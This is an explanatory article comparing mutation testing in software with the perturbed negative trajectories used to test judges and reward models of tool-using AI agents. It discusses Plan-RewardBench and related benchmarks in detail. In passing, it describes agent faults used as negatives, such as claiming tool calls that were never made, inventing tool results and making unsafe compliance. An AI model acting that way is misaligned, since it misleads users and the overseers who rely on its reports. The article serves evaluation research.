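# Mutation testing and perturbed negatives in agent reward benchmarks

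## What are perturbed negatives, and how does mutation testing bear on them?

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by searching a database, reading a document or placing an order. Developers often use another model to judge whether an agent did its job well, and they test that evaluating model on benchmarks that set good runs beside worse ones. A perturbed negative is a worse run made by editing a fault into a good run according to a fixed rule. Software engineers have done something similar since the 1970s with mutation testing, in which they plant small faults in a program and check whether its tests detect them. Mutation testing has a well-developed theory and some well-known difficulties, and much of both applies to edited agent runs.

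### Trajectories, judges and preference pairs

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's run. It contains the user's request, the agent's reasoning, its tool calls, the tools' responses and the final reply. Suppose a user wants a hotel in Lyon for two nights, at no more than 120 euros a night, with free cancellation. The agent's search tool returns only names and nightly prices: hotel A at 95 euros, hotel B at 110 and hotel C at 90. A separate policy tool shows that A and B offer free cancellation and C does not. The agent searches, reads A's policy, books A and reports a total of 190 euros. This trajectory is correct because the hotel meets all of the user's conditions, the agent checked the cancellation policy, which the search results didn't include, and the total is right.

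A judge is any evaluator of trajectories. Some judges are language models that read a run under written instructions and return a verdict. Others are reward models, which return a number. Developers train a reward model on preference pairs, each of which holds two responses to the same request, one chosen as better and one rejected. The usual training rule, as Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores r₁ and r₂ into a probability that the first response is the better one:

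p = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Only the gap between the scores matters, and equal scores give a probability of one half. Developers use the trained model in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train the agent to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. In best-of-N sampling, a system generates N candidates and keeps the one with the top score. Neither method penalizes a fault that does not lower the score, so it matters which faults a judge can detect.

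In its simplest form, a reward benchmark is a collection of preference pairs with known answers. A judge's score is its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it rates the chosen member above the rejected one. Guessing gives 50 per cent. Malik and colleagues instead set one right answer against three wrong ones, which lowers the guessing rate to 25 per cent and leaves more room between the score from guessing and a good judge's score.

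Most such benchmarks compare single responses. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that compares pairs of whole trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair have the same available tools and user request, so they differ only in what the agent did. The judge sees the reasoning, tool calls and tool responses in both, and picks the better trajectory by criteria such as planning quality and whether the tool responses support the agent's statements.

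### Why benchmarks include hard negatives

The easiest way to make a pair is to have a strong language model write the chosen response and a weak one write the rejected response. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) objected in *RM-Bench* that a reward model can do well on such pairs by recognising the strong model's style. Style is no help in one of their examples, where two one-sentence accounts of Schrödinger's cat differ in a single word. The correct one names quantum superposition and the wrong one names entanglement. A reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47 respectively, which by the Bradley–Terry formula is a preference of just over 50 per cent for the correct sentence. A longer version of the wrong sentence scored 4.66, higher than the correct one. In the parts of the benchmark where the rejected response had the more attractive style, Skywork-Reward, among the best reward models of the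 time, was only 46.6 per cent accurate.

A hard negative is a response or trajectory that is worse than its partner but often not recognised as worse. Without hard negatives, the leading judges all score near the top of the scale and the benchmark cannot rank them. Malik and colleagues built a new version of RewardBench and found that the leading models on the original scored 20 or more points lower on it, though some of that drop may come from using four candidates instead of two.

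However, a low score may mean that the rejected items are subtly worse, or that some of them are not worse at all. Nobody can tell a hard negative from a wrong label by accuracy alone, so the origin of the negatives matters a great deal.

A negative made by editing a good run shares the original's length, tone and formatting, so superficial cues do little to distinguish the two. The builder also knows which step holds the fault and what kind of fault it is. The rules that Wang and colleagues use include dropping or swapping one of the user's constraints, introducing a numeric or budget mistake, and substituting one entity for another. Nobody has to read and compare the two runs to label them. *BabelJudge* (2026) takes this furthest. Its principle, labelling by degradation, is to start from a reference trajectory, apply one of nine perturbations, and always count the reference as the correct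 member of the pair. These labels are right only if the edit made the run worse.

### Mutation testing

A program that passes all its tests may be correct, or the tests may be too weak to expose its faults. Mutation testing measures how weak the tests are. Jia and Harman, in *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing*, trace the idea to a student paper that Richard Lipton wrote in 1971. The idea reached working programmers through *Hints on Test Data Selection* by DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978).

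The tester starts with a program that passes its tests and applies operators to it, each a rule for making one small change to the program's text. *LittleDarwin* (Parsai, Murgia and Demeyer, 2017), which describes a mutation tool for Java, lists nine default operators, including one that turns a + b into a − b and one that turns a >= b into a < b. Each application yields a mutant, a copy of the program with that single change. The tester then runs the tests on every mutant. A test kills a mutant if the mutant's result on that test differs from the original program's. A mutant survives if no test kills it, which usually points to a gap in the tests.

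*Cerebro* (Garg, Ojdanic and colleagues, 2021) works through a function that returns the largest of three integers and has eleven mutants. The call max(1, 2, 0), which should return 2, kills six of them. Adding the calls max(2, 0, 1) and max(0, 1, 2) kills three more. The remaining two are equivalent mutants, which no test can kill because they return the same value as the original on every input. Equivalent mutants arise easily. For example, changing >= to > in a function that returns the larger of two numbers affects only the case in which the numbers are equal, and then returning either one gives the same result.

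Equivalent mutants reveal nothing about the quality of the tests, so the standard measure leaves them out. DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, defines the mutation score of a program P under a set of tests T as

ms(P, T) = |DM(P, T)| / (|M(P)| − |EM(P)|)

where M(P) is the set of mutants, EM(P) the equivalent ones among them, and DM(P, T) those that give a different result from P on at least one test. In the example of Garg and colleagues, the first call alone scores 6 / (11 − 2), or 67 per cent, and the three calls together score 100 per cent. If the tester failed to remove the two equivalent mutants, the same three calls would score 9 / 11, or 82 per cent, and no further test could raise the figure. Finding the equivalent mutants takes human effort, and Jia and Harman name this as a barrier to wider use of the method.

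Not every killable mutant is worth having either. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, calls a mutant valid if it is syntactically correct, so that it compiles, and useful if it also behaves differently from the original on only a small fraction of the test cases. Changing a constant from 0 to 1000, for example, may produce a program that compiles but goes wrong on every input. Any test would kill that mutant, so killing it is no evidence that a test suite is thorough. Similarly, an edited run in a reward benchmark must be one that an agent could have produced, and its fault must not be obvious.

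Two assumptions connect success against these artificial faults with success against real ones. The first, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that programmers write nearly correct programs. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, state that either the program computes the intended function or some other program close to it does. If so, the tester only needs to rule out programs close to the one written. There are still many of these, but the second assumption, the coupling effect, reduces the number further. It is that tests which catch simple errors will in many cases also catch much more complex ones, so mutants with a single change are enough. *Fault-Based Testing* offers a reason to believe this. A complex error consists of several small changes, and a test that exposes one of them will also expose the complex error unless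 the other changes mask the effect.

Both assumptions are empirical, and neither is obviously true of agents. Applied to agents, the first would mean that they fail by departing slightly from a good run. The coupling effect would mean that a judge that catches single edited steps will also catch the complex failures agents produce on their own.

### The correspondence

Several researchers have applied the method to judges. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, takes correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent, changes one step in each, and reruns the edited calls so that the tool responses are real. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, does much the same with agents that work in electronic health records, and calls the good run the parent and the edited copy the mutant. Outside agent evaluation, *Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (2026) applies mutation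 operators to class diagrams, which show the kinds of object in a software system, and uses the damaged diagrams to test language models that assess class diagrams.

| Mutation testing | Agent reward benchmark |
|---|---|
| Program | Parent: the good trajectory |
| Operator | Editing rule |
| Mutant | Perturbed negative |
| Test | Judge |
| Kill: the mutant's result differs from the program's on a test | Kill: the judge prefers the parent, or flags the copy and not the parent |
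| Equivalent mutant: behaves like the program on every input | Equal-quality edit: leaves the trajectory as good as its parent under the benchmark's stated criteria |

In both columns, the purpose of the faults is to measure the detector. No test can kill an equivalent mutant, but a judge that must choose between two equally good runs will sometimes pick the parent by luck, and this difference matters for scoring.

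The table looks tidier than the practice. Here are five edits that a simple rule could make to the Lyon trajectory:

1. The reply gives the total as 290 euros.
2. The policy check disappears, and everything else stays as it was.
3. The agent books C, and the reply says that C is non-refundable.
4. The agent runs the same search twice.
5. The agent checks, books and reports B in place of A.

A judge can tell from the prices in the record that the reply with 290 euros is false. Booking C breaks one of the user's conditions, and the reply says so, so most judges should easily catch it. The missing policy check is harder to detect. The agent still books A, A can still be cancelled free of charge, and the reply is identical, but without the check the agent had no grounds for believing that the hotel met the user's condition. Mohammadi and Ghafouri both include faults of this kind: a refund issued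 without an eligibility check and a medical order placed without the required laboratory check.

The repeated search wastes a call and changes nothing else. The switch to B changes the policy check, the booking, and the name and total in the reply. But B costs 110 euros a night, which is under the limit, and can be cancelled for free, and the agent verified this before booking. The user set a ceiling and did not ask for the cheapest room, so the run with B satisfies the request as well as the run with A. The switch is therefore an equal-quality edit, and labeling it as worse is a benchmark error.

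### Where the correspondence breaks

In software, a mutant only has to behave differently from the original program, and it may even be better. Under the competent programmer hypothesis, if a program is wrong, a correct one lies close by and may be among the mutants. Budd and colleagues ask for test data on which the original gives the right answers and which distinguishes it from every neighbour that is not equivalent to it. If the original is wrong and a neighbour is correct, the original fails on any input that distinguishes the two, so a mutant that improves on the original helps the tester find a real bug.

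A perturbed negative has to be worse than the original run, because the benchmark fixes in advance which member of the pair is worse. If the edit improves the run, the label is backwards and the benchmark penalises any judge that ranks the pair correctly. If the edit makes the run different but no worse, neither ranking is correct. The switch from A to B is an example of this second case. In a program, it would be an ordinary mutant that any test comparing the name of the booked hotel would kill, but in a trajectory it does no damage. The edits that mislabel a pair therefore include many besides the counterparts of equivalent mutants.

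Ghafouri's controls cover only part of this class. The study includes 416 faulty trajectories and 60 harmless edits, which reorder the fields of a request or add a trailing zero to a reported number. These edits preserve the meaning of the run, as an equivalent mutant preserves the behaviour of a program. They are a sensible check that a judge does not react to editing as such, but they do not show how it treats two different and equally good courses of action. Malik and colleagues come closer to testing this, though only with single responses. The Ties subset of RewardBench 2 asks questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. It rewards a model for scoring all the right answers above the wrong ones while keeping the right answers' scores close together, which a plain chosen-and-rejected pair cannot measure.

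The other difference is that equivalence is a claim about all of a program's inputs, which are usually unlimited. Budd and colleagues prove that no automatic method can, in general, produce test data that separates a program from every nearby program not equivalent to it. If such a method existed, one could decide whether a neighbour is equivalent to the original by running both on the data and checking whether the results agree. But equivalence is undecidable for most programming languages of interest, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Testers therefore have to work with approximations.

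A trajectory records a single run, so checking whether two trajectories are identical only requires comparing their text. This avoids the undecidable problem, but it also removes the other inputs that could reveal a fault. Suppose the Lyon agent were an ordinary program with its policy check deleted. A tester could run this mutant on a city where the first hotel under the price limit is non-refundable, see it book the wrong room, and count the mutant as killed. The trajectory covers only Lyon, where the agent happened to book a hotel with free cancellation, and there is no other run to show that the omission matters. Someone has to judge that an agent that books without checking has done worse even when the booking turns out well.

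The difficulty therefore lies in defining quality rather than in computation, and benchmarks define quality differently. Mohammadi's support desk has a written procedure that requires the eligibility check, so skipping it is a fault even if the refund was due and the amount correct. Ghafouri's lowest severity level covers departures from process with no plausible effect on the patient, which still count as faults. If only the outcome were judged, the same edits would be equal-quality edits. Whether the repeated search in Lyon is a fault also depends on the criteria. Wang and colleagues treat inefficiency as less serious than fabrication, but they use runs with redundant calls as negatives, so under their criteria the run with two searches could rightly rank below its parent.

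A stricter written criterion does not always help. None of the eight rules in Mohammadi's rule-based checker specifies the sequence in which the agent must use its tools, so the checker missed all 50 edited runs in which the agent looked up the order a second time instead of reading the policy. An additional rule that required the full sequence of steps caught all 50, with no false alarms on the 100 scripted correct runs. But when Mohammadi applied this rule to 47 runs by a real agent, all of which the original checker had passed, it flagged 27.

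## How does a working benchmark build its negatives?

Plan-RewardBench, by Wang and colleagues, contains 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Its negatives come from agents' own failures, edits by a language model, and edits by fixed rules. Language models score every trajectory, original or edited, and those scores, rather than the edits, determine which trajectory in a pair is labeled better.

### Collecting the runs

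The tasks come from Toucan, a collection of agent runs with realistic tools and recorded tool responses. Wang and colleagues had agents make several new attempts at each selected task, varying the language model (six in total), the system prompt, the random seed and other settings. These attempts produced both good runs and natural mistakes in the same tool environment. Simple checks then removed runs that had malformed tool calls, failed to execute or were otherwise degenerate.

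Wang and colleagues added edited trajectories to this pool of candidates. Of all the trajectories in the finished benchmark, both chosen and rejected, 70 per cent are natural, 22 per cent are language-model edits and 8 per cent are rule-based edits. The paper does not report the split for the negatives alone. If every trajectory appeared in only one pair and every edited one were rejected, edits would make up 60 per cent of the negatives, and rule-based edits 16 per cent.

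### The edits

The rules are deterministic and differ between the benchmark's four task families. The last column of the table covers rejected runs from all three sources.

| Family | Pairs | What the agent should do | Rule-based edits | Most common fault in rejected runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex planning | 484 | Complete a task with several steps or constraints | Drop or swap a constraint on budget, time or order; break a dependency between steps; make an arithmetic or budget mistake; replace an entity with a similar one | Redundant calls (53.9%) |
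| Error recovery | 361 | Diagnose a tool error, then fix the call or change approach | Repeat the failed call unchanged; give up too early; misdiagnose the error | Unchanged repeats (27.2%) |
| Tool irrelevance | 275 | Recognise that no available tool helps, and answer directly or admit the limit | Add an unnecessary call; claim an ability the agent lacks; invent a tool call or its result | Claims of tool use without a call (43.7%) |
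| Safety refusal | 51 | Refuse harmful requests promptly and answer harmless ones | Refuse late; comply; plead inability where the agent should refuse on safety grounds | Unsafe compliance (44.2%) |

Wang and colleagues discard an edited run if its text unintentionally contradicts the recorded tool responses, if it changes the user's request, or if its format or length reveals the edit. Contradictions that a rule inserts on purpose are allowed. Each family also has its own validity checks. The paper does not detail these checks or explain where the tool response comes from when a rule adds or alters a call.

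None of the stated conditions requires the edit to make the run worse. Switching from hotel A to hotel B in the Lyon example would meet them all, even though it leaves the run just as good.

The language-model edits are more restricted. The editing model, GPT-5 according to the paper's list, starts from a top-scoring run and introduces one fault, such as a weaker recommendation or reliance on a constraint the user has since changed. It may rewrite only the text the user sees, in a similar style, and must leave every tool call and response unchanged. In the Lyon run, it could misstate the total but could not remove the policy check or book another hotel, because those are tool calls. This restriction keeps every response matched to its call but excludes many of the mistakes agents make with tools.

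### From scores to labels

Three judges score each candidate from 1 to 5 using written criteria for its family. The candidate's score is the median of their scores, and a majority vote decides what kind of fault it has. There is a further review if the scores differ by two points or more, the judges disagree about a critical fault such as a safety violation, or candidates tie. Any case that is still ambiguous after the review is excluded.

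This differs from *BabelJudge*, where the edit alone determines the label. If an edit does no damage, the judges can score the new run as high as its parent, and it need not become a negative. But a run with a real fault may also be left out of the negatives if the judges overlook the fault.

The criteria determine what counts as damage. For planning tasks, a run scores 1 if it attributes a fact to a tool whose responses do not contain it. A complete and correct run with one or two redundant calls scores 4, and only a run without redundancy scores 5. In one published pair, the agent has already solved an equation for a total of 30, and the user asks what would happen if the total were 50. Both runs reach the right solutions, but the rejected run scores one point lower because it first makes an unnecessary call to add up 5, 10 and 15 again.

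Wang and colleagues pair a high-scoring run without critical faults (the chosen run) with a lower-scoring candidate (the rejected run). A gap of one point makes a hard pair, and a larger gap makes an easy one. They also take length and the proportion of tool text into account so that a judge cannot succeed by relying on superficial cues. The chosen run need not be the parent of the rejected one. When an edited run is paired with some other good run, the pair loses much of the advantage of editing, because the fault may not be the only difference between them. Wang and colleagues do not report how many edited runs are paired with their own parents.

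In the final step, a judge compares the two runs in a pair, and the pair stays in the benchmark only if the judge prefers the run with the higher score. Wang and colleagues describe this check as independent, but they list the same two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, for the scoring, the review and the final comparison. If both models misjudge a certain kind of fault, the comparison is unlikely to reveal it. The list also doesn't show how two models make up a panel of three. None of the models that produced or edited runs served on the panel, although GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are closely related.

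A chosen run may still not be good. In another published pair, a parent in Tampa Bay asks whether storms threaten the children's soccer practice, but the agent's only tools search for wallpapers. Both replies admit that the agent lacks a weather tool, then offer to look up the weather with other tools, which is impossible. The rejected reply also asks which weather website the parent prefers, implying that the agent can browse the web. The ranking is defensible, but the chosen run contains the same kind of false claim that makes the rejected one a negative.

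### What the human audit measured

Two annotators independently picked the better run in 291 of the pairs, namely all 51 safety pairs and 80 from each of the other families. A senior annotator settled their disagreements. Wang and colleagues report the result as Cohen's kappa, a measure of how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of pairs on which the annotators agreed and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.86 for safety refusal, 0.81 for tool irrelevance, 0.75 for error recovery and 0.71 for complex planning. If chance agreement is one half, as it would be for two people guessing between two runs, a kappa of 0.71 means the annotators disagreed on about one planning pair in seven.

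Wang and colleagues take these figures to confirm that the labels are reliable, but kappa measures the annotators' agreement with each other, not with the labels. If both annotators preferred the rejected run in ten pairs, those pairs would still count as agreements. The paper does not report how often the final human choice differed from the benchmark's, which is needed to estimate the share of wrong labels.

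When two annotators disagree about which of two runs is better, one of them must contradict the label. Assuming the same chance level, the average annotator therefore contradicted at least 7 per cent of the labels on the planning pairs. This is not the labels' error rate, since the annotator may have been wrong.

The paper also does not report judges' accuracy separately for natural, model-edited and rule-edited negatives, or how many candidates of each kind the filters removed. Readers therefore cannot tell from the paper whether rule-edited negatives are harder than natural ones or more often mislabelled. The public release includes the trajectory pairs, prompts and evaluation scripts, but the paper's description of it does not mention a source label for each run.

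### How judges scored

Wang and colleagues tested 21 evaluators, all models from 2025 or earlier. For judges that compare two runs, they presented each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second position. The overall score is the unweighted average over seven groups of pairs: four kinds of planning task and the three other families.

Qwen-Plus, a general language model, had the highest average, at 69.96 per cent. Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, a reward model that scores each trajectory separately, came fourth with 69.21. These differences are too small to establish a ranking. Safety refusal has only 51 pairs but counts as much towards the average as error recovery, which has 361, so three more correct safety pairs would raise a judge's average by 0.84 points, more than the gap between first and fourth place. Qwen-Plus also generated 17.5 per cent of the trajectories, so some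 of those it judged were its own.

The spread within families is much larger. On safety refusal, the general language models scored from 40.69 to 84.80 per cent, with GPT-5 the highest, while the six reward models that give a single score all scored between 49 and 59 per cent. This family also controls poorly for length. Its rejected runs average 2,233 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and its chosen runs 1,219, so a model could use length to tell them apart. In every other group, the two averages differ by no more than about 5 per cent.

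GPT-5, the best judge of refusals, scored 45.82 per cent on the hard multi-turn planning tasks. With 73 pairs, that is indistinguishable from guessing. Redundant calls are the main fault in more than half of all rejected planning runs, so GPT-5 may have failed to detect them or given them little weight. Wang and colleagues found a related pattern in the tool-irrelevance family, where judges often chose agents that made needless tool calls over agents that answered directly.

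Accuracy also fell with input length. It was fairly stable under 4,000 tokens and dropped sharply above 32,000, where several evaluators did worse than chance. It fell most for the judges that read two runs together, and Wang and colleagues suggest that the doubled input is the cause. But probably few inputs were longer than 32,000 tokens. The longest single run has 29,622, so an input can exceed 32,000 only if both runs count towards it, and the average run is under 7,000 in every group. When results are grouped by number of turns instead, the language-model judges have their largest lead over the single-score reward models on runs of 31 turns or more, averaging 65.8 per cent against 52.0.

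### Benchmarks without edited runs

Other benchmarks use failures that agents produced on their own, labelled by people, so their builders don't have to establish whether an edit did damage. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) contains 1,302 runs by web agents built on four language models. For each run, an expert recorded whether the agent succeeded, whether it risked unwanted side effects, and whether it repeated actions without making progress. Judges must predict these answers for one run at a time. No language-model judge in the main comparison reached 70 per cent precision, so at least three in ten of the runs that each judge accepted as successful had failed.

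A builder who uses natural failures as negatives does not control how hard they are. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reanalysed this dataset and found that judges wrongly accept failed runs more often when the agent is stronger. One GPT-4o judge accepted between 4.7 and 17.9 per cent of failed runs, depending on the agent. Adjusting for differences between agents and between benchmarks weakened the trend. It was still in the same direction for all 15 evaluators, but was statistically clear for only four.

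Human labelling also leaves open how to define quality, and benchmarks treat redundant steps differently. *CUARewardBench* (2025), which covers 272 runs by agents that operate desktop software, largely leaves such steps out of its step labels because they do little harm and annotators find them hard to identify reliably. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Fan, Chen and colleagues had people label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or incorrect. Redundant restatements and reasonable exploration count as neutral, and only repeating a failed action without a real change of approach counts as an error. The models they examined had the most trouble with neutral steps and often labelled them correct. In Plan-RewardBench, by contrast, redundancy is the most common reason for rejecting a planning run.

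In *ToolPRMBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) compare single steps instead of whole runs. Each of their nearly 1,000 items has a shared history, a correct next action and an incorrect one. They obtain the incorrect action in two ways. In offline sampling, a model receives a reference run up to a certain step and proposes the next action. The proposal becomes the incorrect action unless it is equivalent to the reference action, by rules that compare the tool name and the main arguments, in which case they discard the item. In online sampling, an agent attempts the whole task, and Li and colleagues keep only the failed runs. A language model with access to a reference solution then finds the first wrong step and writes a correct action to replace it. This reverses the usual method of editing a correct action to introduce an error, because here the agent makes the error itself and the edit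 corrects it. Li and colleagues also insert errors into correct runs, but only to make extra training data.

Both methods can mislabel an item. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run may not be the only valid solution, so a rejected proposal can be equally good, and that the annotating model may pick the wrong step or correct it badly. Three language models therefore vote on whether the chosen action is strictly better. Items with unanimous approval are kept, those with unanimous rejection are removed, and people check some of the split votes. In a random sample of 100 verified items, human judgement agreed with the models on 96. Unlike kappa in Plan-RewardBench, this figure compares human judgements with the verdicts used to check the labels, but with a sample of 100, the true disagreement rate could be from about 2 to 10 per cent.

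## What does a sound editing rule specify?

Plan-RewardBench and ToolPRMBench filter their negatives after making them. A carefully written editing rule prevents many of the bad ones. Software testers have worked on this problem for decades, and some of their solutions apply here.

### How testers choose operators

Testers usually derive operators from mistakes programmers make. Mothra, a mutation system for Fortran, had 22 operators, which its developers based on studies of programmer errors and refined over more than ten years. Offutt, Lee and colleagues explain in *An Experimental Determination of Sufficient Mutation Operators* that each operator makes only one simple change because of the coupling effect.

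Even so, 22 operators produce many mutants. A three-line function that returns the smaller of two numbers has 44. Offutt and colleagues therefore asked how many operators a tester could drop, which is called selective mutation. For each of ten short programs, they built tests that killed every non-equivalent mutant from a subset of the operators, then ran those tests on the mutants from all 22. Tests built from just five operators, which alter expressions (for example, by replacing > with <), killed 99.5 per cent of the full set on average. These five operators produced 2,151 mutants, compared with 9,587 from all 22. Tests built from the other 17 did less well, killing only 81 per cent of the full set on a program that finds the median of three numbers.

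A small set of operators is sufficient only relative to the larger set it replaces. Parsai and Demeyer (2019), in *Do Null-Type Mutation Operators Help Prevent Null-Type Faults?*, studied faults involving null, which marks a missing object in Java. They wrote tests for a small video-rental program that killed every non-equivalent mutant from three general-purpose tools. They then applied four new operators modelled on common null faults, which produced 26 mutants. The tests missed four of these, of which one was equivalent and three revealed real gaps in the tests. Similarly, a set of editing rules that covers wrong amounts and wrong hotels may miss an entire class of agent mistakes, such as ignoring a tool's error message.

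The method of Offutt and colleagues doesn't transfer directly to benchmarks, because it relies on adding tests until they kill every selected mutant, and a benchmark builder can't extend a judge in this way. The nearest substitute would be to run many judges and check whether their scores on a few rules predict their scores on the rest.

Google had a different problem. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović, Ivanković and colleagues, 2021) reports that the company's developers at first rated 85 per cent of the mutants they saw as unproductive. An unproductive mutant is either trivially equivalent to the original or killable only by a test that nobody should write. For example, a test could detect a mutant that changes a list's initial capacity from 64 to 16, but it would be checking a detail that the program's users don't care about.

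Petrović and colleagues wrote more than a hundred rules for which code the tool should not mutate. Early rules for logging, time limits and configuration flags seem to have raised the share of productive mutants from about 15 to 80 per cent, and later rules raised it to 89 per cent. Google also left out the operator that inserts an absolute value, one of the five that Offutt and colleagues had kept, because in Google's code it mostly acted on counts and times, which are already positive.

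Trajectories contain similar material, such as the order of the fields in a request. A useless edit wastes a few minutes of a developer's time at Google, but it does more harm in a benchmark, where it becomes an item with a wrong label. Google's rules sometimes suppress a useful mutant, and Petrović and colleagues accept this because the tool can make far more mutants than developers can read. A benchmark builder with plenty of runs to edit can also accept losing some useful edits.

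### Five parts of a trajectory operator

An operator for programs can be very short because the computer does the remaining work. The compiler rejects a malformed mutant, and running the mutant shows everything that follows from the change. A trajectory is a finished record, so nothing recomputes the later steps after an edit. The rule itself has to cover them. It should specify where it applies, what must be true first, the edit, how to repair or replay the later steps, and which quality criterion the edit breaks. Here is such a rule for deleting the policy check from the Lyon run:

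| Part | Deleting the policy check |
|---|---|
| Where it applies | A policy call for the hotel that the agent later books |
| Condition | The parent is a good run, the user asked for free cancellation, and nothing else in the record shows the hotel's policy |
| Edit | Remove the call and its response |
| Repair or replay | Remove later text that relies on the response, and run the booking again |
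| Criterion | The agent must verify each of the user's conditions before booking |

The condition prevents harmless deletions. If the user had not asked for free cancellation, the agent would not have needed to check the policy. If the search results had already listed the cancellation terms, the policy call would have been redundant, and deleting it would improve the run under criteria that penalise redundancy.

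The repair prevents a second fault. Suppose that after the policy check the agent wrote in its reasoning that A offers free cancellation. If this sentence stays, the agent states a fact it never looked up, and a judge could reject the run for the invented fact without noticing the missing check. The final reply can cause the same problem, but cutting a promise of free cancellation from it would make the reply less informative, which is also a second difference. It may therefore be better to apply the rule only to runs whose replies don't mention cancellation. Mohammadi deals with a similar problem when deleting the eligibility check from a refund. The edited agent refunds the order total, which it has already looked up, because the authorised amount would no longer have a source.

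Running the booking again may be necessary even though reading a policy changes nothing in the hotel's system. Some booking tools might require a code that the policy tool supplies. The booking would then fail, and the edited run would contain a different fault from the one intended.

The criterion limits the rule to benchmarks that judge the process as well as the outcome. Recording the criterion with each rule also lets a builder find the affected items if the benchmark's standards change.

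### Words, calls and replay

The repair depends on what the rule edits. The table compares three approaches, again using the Lyon run.

| Approach | Example | Resulting record |
|---|---|---|
| Edit only the agent's words | The reply gives the total as 290 euros | Possible: every call keeps its real response |
| Edit a call and replay it | The agent books C, and the tool confirms C for 180 euros | Possible, if the agent's later text fits the new response |
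| Edit a call without replay | The agent books C, and the tool confirms A for 190 euros | Impossible |

The safest approach is to edit only words, as Wang and colleagues require for the language-model edits in Plan-RewardBench. But such edits can't introduce faults into the tool calls themselves.

The last approach produces invalid edits. The user wanted free cancellation, which C does not offer, and the pair is supposed to test whether a judge notices. But a judge, or even a short program, can reject the edited run without knowing what the user asked for, because the call names C and the response names A. A high score on such pairs is therefore weak evidence that the judge can recognise a bad booking. A reward model trained on them may learn to look for a mismatch that a real agent could hardly cause, since the environment writes the responses.

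The closest equivalent in software is a mutant that does not compile. The compiler rejects it before any test runs, so it provides no information about the tests. In Go, for instance, deleting a line can leave a variable unused, which the compiler treats as an error. Petrović and colleagues' tool repairs such a mutant by adding a reference to the variable so that the mutant compiles. Trajectories have no compiler, so the builder has to supply the check. Mohammadi, for example, automatically tests whether the replayed responses are consistent with the edited calls.

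Replaying one call after an edit may not be enough. Liao, Zhao and Cao (2026), in *UnifiedPlayers*, train three models together: one sets mathematics problems, one solves them with Python code, and one writes programs that check the solutions. Five fixed rules damage each solution to create examples for the checking programs to reject. One problem asks for the smallest multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. The solver's code goes through the multiples of 30 and correctly finds 2220. A rule changes the step size from 30 to 31, runs the code again and records the new output, 2200. The code and its output now match, but the rule leaves the other steps unchanged, so the solver appears to read 2200 and then answer 2220. The solution still ends with the right answer, and a checking program could reject it merely because that answer differs from the code's output.

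This rule also lacks a condition, namely that the edit must change the output. It picks a number in the code at random, so it could change the search's upper limit from 10,000 to 10,001, which has no effect. It also doesn't require the original solution to be correct.

Two of Liao and colleagues' other rules are sound because they keep each output with the code that produced it. One deletes only reasoning steps, since removing code would leave an output with no source. The other swaps neighbouring steps but moves each piece of code together with its output. A third rule is unsound because it relabels Python code as bash but keeps the original output. The solver's only tool runs Python, and the same code would not have worked in bash, so no real run could contain this record.

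*BabelJudge* lists nine ways to edit a trajectory but doesn't describe replaying the trajectory after any of them. One edit reverses the text of an argument. In the paper's sample run, an agent requests the weather in Paris and the tool returns 15 degrees and partly cloudy. If the edit changed "Paris" to "siraP" and left the response alone, the trajectory would show the tool returning weather for a city that doesn't exist. The paper reports results only for edited text responses, so it doesn't show how judges treat the edited trajectories.

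Only some edits require replay. In the clinical study by Ghafouri, altered requests for data must be replayed, but an altered order can keep its old acknowledgement because the server acknowledges every order without saving it. Ghafouri also updates the final answer if it mentions a value that the edit changed.

### Operators drawn from real defects

The rules so far are based on what their builders thought could go wrong. *MUBRIC* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead derives its rules from defects in real responses. The purpose is to improve rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria that a language model uses to score a response. If a rubric gives a damaged response the same score as the original, it is probably missing a criterion.

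Yang and colleagues started with 1,000 tasks, each with a preferred and a less preferred response. A language model, told which response was preferred, listed the specific defects in the other. It then grouped similar defects from different tasks and turned each group into an operator, producing 201 operators. Each operator specifies a type of change (such as omitting or fabricating something), the aspect of quality it harms, when it applies, and how to make the edit. Logical correctness is the most common target, with 43 operators, followed by factual accuracy with 31.

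These fields cover most of the template above. The operators edit single responses, so there is no replay, but some edits still need repair. In one example, a user wants a web page that displays a submitted job title and city. The operator makes the code return to the input form instead of the results page, and changes the accompanying explanation to match. Both versions got full marks under the original rubric. The defect exposed this gap, and under the revised rubric the faulty version lost 11.5 points out of 100.

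A language model applies the operators, and another check by a language model confirms that the defect is present and makes the response worse. The check should remove many harmless edits but may also remove real defects that language models tend to overlook.

Yang and colleagues tested the finished rubrics on 703 new pairs of responses, using two language models as judges. With the rubrics, the judges picked the preferred response 57.3 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for the best of six existing methods. Several of those methods scored below 45 per cent, which suggests that ties counted as errors.

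A further experiment with one of the judges tested operator design more directly. Rubrics refined with the 201 operators reached an accuracy of 51.8 per cent. When a language model invented operators for each task instead, accuracy was 44.2 per cent, lower than the 47.9 per cent that the rubrics achieved without refinement. This favours operators based on observed defects, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the defects and how much from having a large, varied set to choose from.

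### Operators for class diagrams

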